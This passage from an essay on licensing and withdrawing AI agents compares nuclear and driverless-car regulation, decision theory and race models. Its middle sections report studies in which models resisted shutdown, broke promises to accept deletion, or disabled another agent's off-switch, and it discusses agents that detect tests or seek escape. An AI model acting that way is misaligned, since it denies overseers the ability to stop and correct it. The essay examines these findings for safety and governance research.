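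Engineers therefore calculate the risk from its parts, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. They list events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and multiply by the probability that each safeguard then fails. They then add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage to get the yearly risk.

Suppose a plant loses outside electricity once in 20 years. It has two backup generators, each with a 1-in-50 chance of failing, and an emergency cooling system that fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of losing all of them is

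0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁷,

or one in five million. But if there is also a 1-in-200 chance that a flood disables both generators at once, the risk rises to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, more than 13 times as high. Something similar happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. An earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami that followed disabled most of the backup generators.

The method can mislead people if they leave out a shared cause or a whole sequence of events, but it is still useful for finding weak points. In the example, moving one generator to higher ground would do far more good than adding a third next to the other two.

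People could analyse an agent's safeguards in the same way. A harmful change by the repair agent reaches customers only if the agent proposes it, the guardrail and the monitor both miss it, and the engineers notice too late to reverse it. The company can plant faults to measure how often some of these failures happen. If one misleading log entry can fool the agent, the guardrail and the monitor, it has the same effect as the flood.

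The assessment is harder for an agent than for a pump because an agent might look for a sequence of failures that would let it escape. Engineers can also estimate a pump's failure rate from thousands of similar pumps, but many of the figures for a new kind of agent would have to come from the predictor. The assessment could therefore be no more reliable than the predictor's estimates.

### Shorter reviews

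Since 2024, the US government has tried to speed up reactor licensing. The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to call for efficient licensing that doesn't unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. It also set a faster timetable for certain reactors at existing nuclear sites.

In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that went further. It called for the NRC to decide within 18 months whether to approve building and operating a new reactor, and within one year whether to let an old one keep running. It also directed the NRC to issue final revised regulations within 18 months and to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power.

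Part 53 is a newer set of rules that Congress requested in 2019. The older rules were developed for large reactors cooled by ordinary water, and companies with other designs often had to ask for exemptions. Part 53 is meant for any type of reactor. It relies more on the level of safety a plant achieves and less on particular equipment, so risk assessment has a larger role.

Supporters of these changes point out that delay also harms people, because fossil-fuel plants pollute the air while new reactors wait for approval. Critics worry that the NRC's staff will miss problems if they have to hurry. A deadline doesn't by itself lower the standard, because the NRC can refuse the licence if the evidence is incomplete after 18 months. But officials under political pressure may come to treat it as a deadline for approving the reactor.

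An 18-month review would often be too slow for AI agents, because a company may replace a model several times in that period. A regulator could instead approve the company's process, the agent's permissions and the limits on its use, then carry out a shorter check on each new version. The DMV leaves much of the checking of new software to vehicle manufacturers, which validate their own updates before releasing them. Leaving these checks to an AI company would be risky if retraining could change the agent's goals.

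### Lessons for a regulator of agents

The two systems differ on four points that matter for agents:

| | Driverless cars in California | US power reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The company must satisfy the DMV that the car poses no "unreasonable risk" | The company must provide "reasonable assurance" that the plant will protect the public |
| Signs of failure | Crashes are frequent enough to count and mostly visible, but companies hold the detailed records | Instruments and inspections reveal many faults early; severe accidents are too rare to count |
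| Regulator | Two state agencies that rely heavily on company data | A federal commission with its own inspectors based at each plant |
| Worst accident | Usually a few deaths; $5 million of cover required during testing | Mass evacuation and contaminated land; about $16 billion of cover across the industry |

Neither standard of proof is a number. Covington notes that California's rules don't define "unreasonable risk", which leaves the DMV wide discretion. The NRC has numerical goals, but its final judgement also depends on engineering rules and margins. A regulator of agents would probably need a similar mixture of numerical goals, rules and judgement. It might never start if it waited for a complete numerical standard, but companies could argue that almost any record was good enough if the standard were only a phrase like "unreasonable risk".

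Both systems put the burden of proof on the applicant, and that seems right for agents too. If a regulator had to prove an agent dangerous before refusing it, a lack of evidence would favour the agent. Requiring the company to show that its agent is safe gives it a reason to pay for tests and to build agents that people can test.

A good record should count for more when failures are easier to see. For software repairs, the regulator could follow the California model, with a modest test before release and close monitoring afterwards. If an agent designs other AI systems, the first harmful result might appear years later or remain hidden, so a clean first year would be much weaker evidence of safety. The regulator would have to rely more on analysis before approval, as the NRC does.

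Nuclear regulators have struggled to stay independent. Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split the two jobs because they conflicted. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have fixed terms, but Trump dismissed one in June 2025, and the White House now reviews the commission's major rules. Governments that want to lead in AI will also be tempted to combine promotion with regulation. A predictor could help a regulator that has too few experts, provided the company seeking approval didn't control the predictor.

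The choice between the two models depends mostly on how bad the worst accident could be. California can learn from crashes because even a bad one leaves the regulator and the public able to respond. After Fukushima, more than 150,000 people left their homes, and governments elsewhere reviewed their own reactors. A regulator could license weak agents the way California permits driverless cars, and powerful ones more the way the NRC licenses reactors. But even the NRC's system depends on society surviving the first accident, which it may not do if the accident involves the most dangerous agents.

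### Machines that don't know about the inspector

Cars and reactors don't perform better when a regulator is watching or hide their faults unless people design them to, which sometimes happens. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had discovered the difference by measuring exhaust fumes on ordinary roads.

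Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software that recognised emissions tests, and other engineers could find it in the code. An agent may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet reliably tell from its internal parameters why it behaves as it does. Comparing ordinary use with the official test worked for the diesel cars and should help here too, but it wouldn't expose a treacherous agent that was waiting for more power.

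Copying also weakens the stages because agents can multiply much faster than cars. To double its fleet, Waymo has to buy and equip more cars, which gives regulators time to notice a problem. An agent that passed its tests as ten copies could be running as 10,000 an hour later. If each copy takes a seriously harmful action once in 10,000 working hours, ten copies running day and night would do so about once every six weeks, while 10,000 would do so 24 times a day, not counting any harm they could do by working together.

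California's DMV can restrict a company's fleet size as well as its speed and area, and a company applying to test must identify each car by its number plate, vehicle number and software version. A licence for an agent could likewise set a maximum number of running copies. This limit would be harder to enforce than one on cars, which are visible on public roads, because a copy of an agent can run on any suitable computer. The regulator would need data centres to report which agents they were running. It would also have to require strong protection for the stored model, since a thief who copied it could run the agent without the licence's limits.

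## Whether the step can be reversed

A handoff to an agent can be easy to reverse in some ways and impossible to reverse in others. After suspending an agent's licence, a regulator still has to get the agent out of use. The payment company might switch off its repair agent immediately, or withdraw the underlying model so that nobody runs it again. It would then have to learn to work without the agent. If the agent had proved dangerous, people might also want to stop anyone from building another.

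### Switching off a running agent

An operator can normally stop an agent without its cooperation by ending the program or cutting the power. Cooperation matters when the agent can alter the shutdown mechanism, has copies elsewhere, or needs to leave a half-installed change in a safe state. Researchers therefore test whether agents stop when asked.

Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would shut them down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that three of the thirteen models got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

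The philosopher Thorstad is right that these results are weak evidence about what an agent would do during a catastrophe. Nothing harmful was at stake in the test, and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. Researchers at Google DeepMind also found that three leading models completely stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen. But the payment company also needs its agent to stop on an ordinary night, when the instructions may well be unclear.

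A later study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), inserted shutdown requests into recorded programming work and let seven models check whether each request carried the operator's digital signature. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply about 2% of the time. The failure rate never exceeded 0.3% on any of the three sets of tasks for Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it reached 11.7% on one set for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models confirmed the signature and kept working anyway, often because they prioritized finishing the task.

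Without the signature check, Fable 5's rate on one set of tasks rose from zero to 23%. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed genuine requests to stop without the check, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones that the researchers had hidden in files. An agent that obeys any message telling it to stop is easy for attackers to disable. The payment company should therefore sign its shutdown orders and keep a way to cut the power in case the agent ignores them.

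*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much more resistance in situations that put more pressure on the agent. In its test, a simulated person leaves the agent to carry out a decision about its own future, such as accepting deletion or reporting its own fault, and then stays silent. Across 15 models, agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the unwelcome outcome in 26.4% of episodes, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In about a third of the episodes with resistance, the agent promised to take the required step and never did.

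Agents resisted most often when they had to give up access or computing power, doing so in 69% of episodes. The researchers tested only a few such scenarios, but the result matters for gates, which rely on reducing an agent's powers after bad conduct. The company should revoke permissions itself instead of asking the agent to surrender them.

It also helps to make stopping the default. The agent blocked the outcome in 24% of episodes when it had to take the step itself, but in less than 18% when the step was scheduled to happen unless it interfered. The repair agent's permissions could expire every morning unless an engineer renewed them.

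Some resistance to removal protects other people. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. A company can remove that reason to resist by keeping its own copy of whatever the agent stores.

Agents may also protect one another from being shut down. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another agent it had worked well with. The repair agent's off-switch should not depend on a second agent agreeing to press it.

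None of these results rules out more patient resistance. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would get a perfect score on their test if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown. Shutting an agent down also doesn't restore any records it has deleted.

### Copies, habits and knowledge

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it within minutes. If the weights have been published or stolen, anyone with a copy can keep running the model. Qwen 3.8 27B, which had the highest rate of non-compliance in the *ShutdownMod* tests, is an open-weight model, so nobody can recall it. Developers can reverse a handoff only if they have kept the weights private from the start.

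Even when every copy of a model is under control, its users may not be ready to stop using it. In March 2026, the US Department of Defense barred Anthropic's models and allowed six months to phase them out, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Anthropic had insisted on limiting their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Technicians could swap one model for another in minutes, but Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that retraining the people who relied on the old model would take much longer. Some military users delayed the switch because they expected the dispute to end.

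The department had planned to finish by the end of August but missed that date because so many systems contained Claude (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). By 10 September, about 90% of the classified work had moved, and in early October BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The process took about seven months, even though the department can give its staff orders.

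This was a contract dispute, and other companies' models took over the work, so the department still depended on AI but no longer on one supplier. Emil Michael, the official responsible, told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Having a second supplier helps in a dispute or a bankruptcy, but it helps less if a model has a dangerous flaw, because models trained in similar ways may all have it.

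Knowledge of how to build an agent is the hardest thing to take back. Once a company has shown that a training method works, its engineers can take the idea to other employers, and competitors know that the problem has a solution. A predictor could make this worse. If developers approved a design for a powerful agent based on its predictions and the agent later proved dangerous, the design would still exist, along with the predictor's explanation of why it should work. Governments could restrict the computing power needed to rebuild the agent, but they would have to do so indefinitely.

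### What waiting is worth

Economists can calculate how much more evidence a decision needs if nobody can undo it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied the idea to environmental decisions such as building on wild land. Nobody can restore the land afterwards, and people may learn later how much they value it, so waiting has the advantage of keeping both options open.

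The same reasoning works for a handoff. Suppose there are two periods, and a new kind of agent is good with probability 0.9 and bad with probability 0.1. A good agent gains 10 a period and a bad one loses 50, so running an untested agent for one period is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

on average. Suppose also that one period is enough to reveal which kind it is, whether the company runs the agent or waits.

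If the company acts now and can't stop, it gets 4 in each period, or 8 in total. If it can stop a bad agent after one period, it gets 4 and then 0.9 × 10 = 9, or 13 in total. If it waits, it gets nothing in the first period and 9 in the second. Waiting therefore beats an irreversible handoff, but a reversible handoff beats waiting. The ranking changes if a bad agent loses 100 a period:

| Choice | Value if a bad agent loses 50 | Value if a bad agent loses 100 |
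|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way to stop | 8 | −2 |
| Act now, and stop after one period if the agent is bad | 13 | 8 |
| Wait one period, and act only if the agent is good | 9 | 9 |

With the larger loss, the company's best choice is to wait, even though it is certain it can withdraw the agent. Withdrawal prevents only the second period's loss, and the first period's loss is already too large.

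A company that overlooked what it would learn by waiting would make the wrong choice in the irreversible case. It would value waiting at 4, the average result of starting an untested agent one period later, instead of 9, and would act now to get 8. The difference between 9 and 4 is called the quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

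In practice, withdrawal may not work. If a bad agent loses 50 a period, acting now is better than waiting as long as withdrawal has more than a 20% chance of succeeding. If it loses 75, the chance has to be above 80%. If it loses more than 90, waiting is better even if withdrawal is certain to work. Being able to switch off a superintelligent agent in the second period doesn't help if it kills everyone in the first.

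The assumption that waiting reveals the answer favours the case for using a predictor first. If waiting might not reveal it, then at a loss of 50, waiting beats the irreversible handoff only when the chance of learning the answer is above 80%. An unproven predictor wouldn't meet that standard, but one with a long validation record might.

Advocates of iterative deployment could reply that people learn about agents mainly by running them. Suppose that is entirely true, and a bad agent loses 100 a period. Waiting is then worth nothing, because the company would know no more at the end and would still expect to lose by acting. But it could run the agent at a tenth of its full scale for the first period, and at full scale afterwards if it proved good. This is worth

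0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.9,

almost as much as waiting would be if waiting revealed the answer. So a small trial can be worth running when a full-scale handoff isn't. The trial has to limit the damage in the first period, though, and a bad agent has to show itself at the smaller scale, which a patient dishonest one would not.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The example also assumes that stopping is as easy after one period as at the start. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that it rarely is. People can change a technology easily while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy has adapted to it. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his conclusion that by then "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming".

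Part of the difficulty is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct later controls. At first, a few sceptical engineers might use the payment company's repair agent. Two years later, managers might have cut the night shift, customers might expect repairs within a minute, and the agent's supplier might employ lobbyists.

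Validating a predictor first is an attempt to learn about the harm while change is still easy. It can only partly succeed, because the predictor has the least data about new kinds of agent. Gates address the other half of the dilemma by keeping the agent's role small while people learn. This works only if the company limits its reliance on the agent as well as the agent's permissions. It could require engineers to handle all repairs themselves one night a month to check whether they still can.

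### Four withdrawals

People have withdrawn technologies that were already in wide use, with very different delays:

| Product | Early public warning | Withdrawal | Who had the power | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | US road vehicles 1996 (71 years); worldwide 2021 (96 years) | National governments | Other ways to improve petrol, some known from the start |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | Treaty 1987 (13 years); most production in rich countries ended by 1996 (about 22 years) | Governments acting together | New chemicals, which makers developed as the rules tightened |
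| Boeing 737 MAX | October 2018 | March 2019 (four and a half months) | National aviation authorities | Other aircraft |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | April 2025 | February 2026 (nearly ten months), after a failed attempt in August 2025 | OpenAI | Newer models |

American oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to stop engines knocking. Several workers died making the additive, and in 1925 public-health scientists warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison people in cities. Sales paused, but resumed the next year after a government committee found no good reason for a ban. For about four decades after that, industry paid for most of the research on the additive's safety. The US started to restrict lead in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet limits on other pollution. Refiners had known since the 1920s that ethanol also prevented knocking,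 but having a substitute wasn't enough to end the use of lead. The harm was spread thinly over millions of people, and nobody could attribute a particular death to leaded petrol.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, posed a similar problem that was solved much faster. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and governments later set up a fund to help poorer countries stop using CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had less reason to resist because it was developing replacements.

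The ban also needed enforcement. In the 2010s, factories in eastern China were making one of the banned chemicals again. Scientists noticed because they measure the gas in the air around the world, and emissions soon fell. Nobody has a comparable way to detect a banned AI model running in a private data centre.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. A crash in Indonesia in October 2018 killed 189 people. US regulators estimated that, if left uncorrected, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but they kept the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on a fix. A second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the US two days after that. The US grounding lasted 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software and regulators had approved new pilot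 training.

This withdrawal was fast and complete, but it still came one crash too late. As in the two-period example, the ability to stop everything in a few days did not help the people who died before anyone used it.

A model may be hard to withdraw because of the same trait that makes it harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI undid an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. In August, when it released GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT entirely but restored it within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI needed no regulator's permission to withdraw the model, but some users had become attached to it, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes its style as people-pleasing.

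OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o succeeded. OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice and said it had improved the personality of its newer models in response to users' complaints. By then, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, though that is still several hundred thousand people. OpenAI gave low use as a reason, not danger, so the case doesn't show how quickly the company would withdraw a popular model it thought unsafe.

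GPT-4o also remained available to other companies' programs. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end on 14 January 2027. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that supporters were still campaigning eight months after the model left ChatGPT, and that one of them proposed that OpenAI publish the weights. If OpenAI did so, it could not withdraw the model again.

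### What made withdrawal work

Technologies have been withdrawn fastest where an authority could act on suspicion of harm. Aviation regulators grounded the 737 MAX before investigators had explained the second crash, and California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of an accident. Leaded petrol stayed on sale for decades because its critics had to prove harm, and the companies selling it paid for most of the research. For AI agents, an authority that can suspend them should exist before the handoff, and it should have its own access to the evidence.

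Withdrawal was also easier when few organisations controlled the product. The few hundred 737 MAX aircraft belonged to airlines that regulators already supervised, GPT-4o ran on servers OpenAI controlled, and a few companies made most CFCs. An agent with private weights would be similar, but an open-weight agent would be harder to withdraw than any of these products.

Having a substitute made a large difference once governments or companies wanted to withdraw a technology. DuPont could give up CFCs because it expected to sell something else, and airlines could fly other aircraft or cancel flights. OpenAI failed to remove GPT-4o when users disliked the replacement and succeeded after most of them had switched. The substitute had to do what people valued in the original, which wasn't always what the maker expected them to value.

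Even when a harmful technology is successfully withdrawn, some of its damage can remain. Lead from old exhaust fumes is still in city soil, and the ozone layer will need several more decades to recover. A withdrawn agent might similarly leave faulty code in thousands of systems, so somebody should keep a full record of its actions to make repairs possible.

### A predictor as the substitute

If the non-agentic predictor stayed in service after the handoff, it could replace some of what an agent does. If the payment company suspended its repair agent, engineers could go back to writing the changes and using the predictor to estimate the chance of an outage. The company could also return individual jobs to engineers when the guardrail blocks something, using this as the safe fallback that Bengio and colleagues provide for.

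With the predictor, the company could still judge repairs, but it would make them more slowly than the agent did. Suppose an engineer needs half an hour for a repair that takes the agent a minute. If the agent makes 20 repairs a night, engineers would need ten hours to do the same work, which two people can manage. If it makes 2,000, they would need 1,000 hours, or 125 people working eight-hour shifts. The company could limit how much essential work it gives the agent, based on what its staff could do with the predictor's help. This limit would be a major sacrifice, because much of the point of having an agent is to do more than the staff can.

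A more serious problem arises if the predictor helped to cause the failure by approving an agent that then did serious harm. Its other verdicts might be wrong too, and the company would be relying on them at the worst time. The 737 MAX could return to service because engineers found and corrected the fault. With the predictor, developers might not be able to tell whether a bad verdict came from too little data, which they could correct by adding the incident to a new dataset, or from a fault in the predictor itself.

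Whether the company can reverse the step also depends on how it built the agent. If ordinary code turns a predictor into an agent by calling it in a loop, engineers can stop the loop and keep the same predictor. But in the agentic version that Bengio now plans, one network would learn both to predict and to choose actions, so there would be no separate predictor to return to. The company would need to save the last version from before that training, along with its validation record, and keep testing it on new cases, because otherwise nobody would have checked it against the agents then in use.

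## How competition could force an early handoff

Building a validation record takes time, and rivals can get ahead of a company that takes that time. Suppose two companies each have a capable predictor, and both predictors rate a powerful new agent as safe. Finding out how far to trust that rating would take two more years of checking the predictors' ratings. Each company knows that the other could build the agent now. If one does, the company that waits loses customers, and the public is exposed to an untested agent anyway. Managers who would never have chosen to act on an unproven rating may then decide that they have to.

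### Two companies that would both rather wait

Suppose the market for the agent is worth 100, and the two companies split it equally if they hand over at the same time. If only one hands over early, it takes 80 and leaves the other 20. Each early handoff also costs each company 20 on average, whoever made it, because a serious accident would damage the whole industry.

| | B waits | B hands over early |
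|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| A hands over early | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 10 by moving early rather than waiting, whatever the other does, so both move early and get 10 each, although they would prefer the 50 each they would get if both waited.

A company that moves early gains 30 in sales and loses 20 through the risk it creates. If that risk cost the company more than 30, it would wait regardless of what its rival did. Most of the harm from a dangerous agent would fall on people outside both companies, so a law that made the companies pay for that harm could remove the dilemma. Such a law would not work for a disaster so large that the company couldn't pay, or one that left nobody alive to sue.

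Verification helps in a different way. Just seeing what B is doing doesn't change A's choice, since moving early is better in both columns. But with an inspector in each company, A can promise to wait only as long as B does. If the inspector catches B handing over before it has won any customers, A hands over too, and B gets 10 instead of 60. If the chance of catching B in time is q, breaking the agreement is worth

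60(1 − q) + 10q = 60 − 50q,

which is less than 50 when q is above 20%. The inspector can therefore miss most violations and still make waiting the better choice. A's threat is also believable, because A does better by joining in than by waiting alone.

False alarms are a bigger problem for such an agreement. If an inspector has a 5% chance each quarter of wrongly reporting a handoff, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is 34%. The companies would need time to check a report before acting on it.

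### A race between several teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the same problem with any number of teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. For a handoff, s could be the share of the necessary validation that a company completes.

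A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, none of which knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all of them choose the same s and one then lowers it by a tiny amount ε, that team's chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now less likely to succeed, by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

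se/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en).

At this level, no team can do better by changing its own safety alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. If µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
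|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does information about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to compensate. When everyone knows the ranking, a close rival gives the leader reason to cut precautions too. With an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 takes only 30% of full precautions.

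These patterns have exceptions. If µ is 1 and two teams have an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows the other's. If µ is 5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The model has only one race and one winner, whereas real companies release new AI systems every few months and copy one another, so its percentages shouldn't be taken literally. But its result about information is relevant to inspectors, because the harmful information in the model is about capability. Inspectors who reported only on precautions could support an agreement to wait without telling each company how close its rival was. Companies currently do nearly the opposite, publishing their systems' test scores and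 keeping much of their safety work private.

A predictor could also make the race worse by forecasting rivals' progress. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk rises from zero when neither team has any information to 42% when both have full information.

### Would a safe method weaken the race?

Armstrong and colleagues suggest favouring lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage, which in the model means raising µ. Bengio hopes that Scientist AI will have much the same effect.

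Bengio told 80,000 Hours that AI companies' behaviour is "locally rational". A company that put safety first would hold back a dangerous model, fall out of the race and become irrelevant. Governments are reluctant to regulate because they fear that safety rules at home would help other countries. But if developers had a demonstrably safe way to build competent AI, most companies would adopt it for commercial reasons, and governments could require it without giving up their lead. Bengio would still want regulation, because some companies would choose a dangerous approach even if a safe one were available.

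This argument is convincing about the choice between two finished methods, but less so about the time needed to validate one. Even if an agent built on Scientist AI were as capable as any other, a company could save two years by not checking the predictor's predictions first. It could also loosen the guardrail by changing a single number, the threshold α, and sell an agent that refused fewer tasks than a rival's. Competition could therefore shorten testing and increase the risk companies allowed, even if they all used the safe design.

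A good predictor might also tempt its owner to act sooner. Suppose a company won't build an agent with more than a 2% chance of causing a disaster. Its staff put the risk at 10%, so it waits. Then it gets a predictor that puts the risk at 1%. If there is an 80% chance that the predictor is reliable, and the risk is still 10% if it isn't, the company should estimate

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%,

and keep waiting. If validation raised the 80% to 90%, the estimate would fall to 1.9% and the company could go ahead. But managers under pressure from a rival will find it easy to quote the 1% and leave out the rest.

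The predictor could just as well put the risk at 30% and stop a handoff the company would otherwise have made. Which effect is larger depends on what companies would do without a predictor. In 2026 they are building powerful agents anyway, so a high risk estimate would probably prevent more early handoffs than a low one would cause. If governments made companies wait, the temptation to hand off early after a low estimate would be a greater concern.

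Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, rejects the argument that the United States must automate AI research before China does, and each company's claim that only it can be trusted to get there first. He thinks neither country nor any of the companies is ready to build such AI safely, and he doesn't expect enough regulation in time. A week earlier he had briefed the UN Security Council, where he says the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic gave speeches very similar to his. Their agreement is encouraging, but it may not prevent an early handoff, since both sides in the two-company example also agree that waiting is better.

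Bengio proposes a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI only by methods with strong safety assurances, would not use it to dominate one another, and would share its benefits. In the race model, the last two terms would reduce enmity, since a country would lose less if another one succeeded first.

### What the companies have promised

The leading companies have written policies on when they would hold back a dangerous model. They all make some allowance for rivals:

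| Company | What should hold a model back | What happens if a rival goes ahead | Main changes in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lack of a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only in certain competitive situations | No duty to delay in a close race with a careless rival | Dropped its general pledge to pause in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Lack of safeguards: before release for a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical | Under the 2025 version, OpenAI may lower its requirements if it announces this and judges that overall risk won't rise much | Added the clause on rivals in April 2025; was rewriting the policy in August 2026 |
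| Google DeepMind | Lack of an acceptable safety case for a model that reaches a critical capability level | Adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Stated this condition in February 2025; extended reviews to some internal uses in September 2025 |

Anthropic's policy is the clearest example of how competition can weaken a safety commitment. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, traces the policy's history. In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards weren't ready when a model reached the next level of danger. A footnote allowed an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly towards a global catastrophe. Medicine has emergency exceptions too, but a regulator usually decides when they apply. By the second version, Anthropic could consider lowering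 its safeguards if any other developer, malicious or not, was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

The third version, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for tools over agents in 2012, led the work on it. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone unless regulators acted.

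Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it must delay until it can do the same.

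Neither rule applies in a close race with a careless rival, when the pressure to hand over early is greatest. Anthropic can still choose to pause in that case, and says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its rules don't cover. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals are creating similar risks anyway, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think a company should be honest rather than leave in place a promise it wouldn't follow. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it could trigger a pause. These are good points, and the old pledge was weaker than many people believed. But Anthropic used to have to justify lowering its safeguards, and now it starts from a lower level and promises more only if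 its rivals do the same or it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Such clauses resemble the conditional promises in the two-company example, but without the inspector, so each company decides for itself whether a rival has gone ahead. If each of two companies can lower its safeguards when the other seems about to act, a rumour may be enough to release both from their commitments.

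In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest danger rating in the company's policy. By September the company was convinced that it had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards and released Astra, although it scrapped a version called Astra 6.1 later that month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. The Critical rating didn't prevent a release, but it did make OpenAI accept considerable overhead that a less careful rival could avoid.

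### Plans to automate AI research

How long companies can wait depends partly on when AI systems will be able to do AI research themselves. A company that hands this work to an agent first may improve its models faster than its competitors and keep extending its lead, but it would also be relying on that agent to design the next one.

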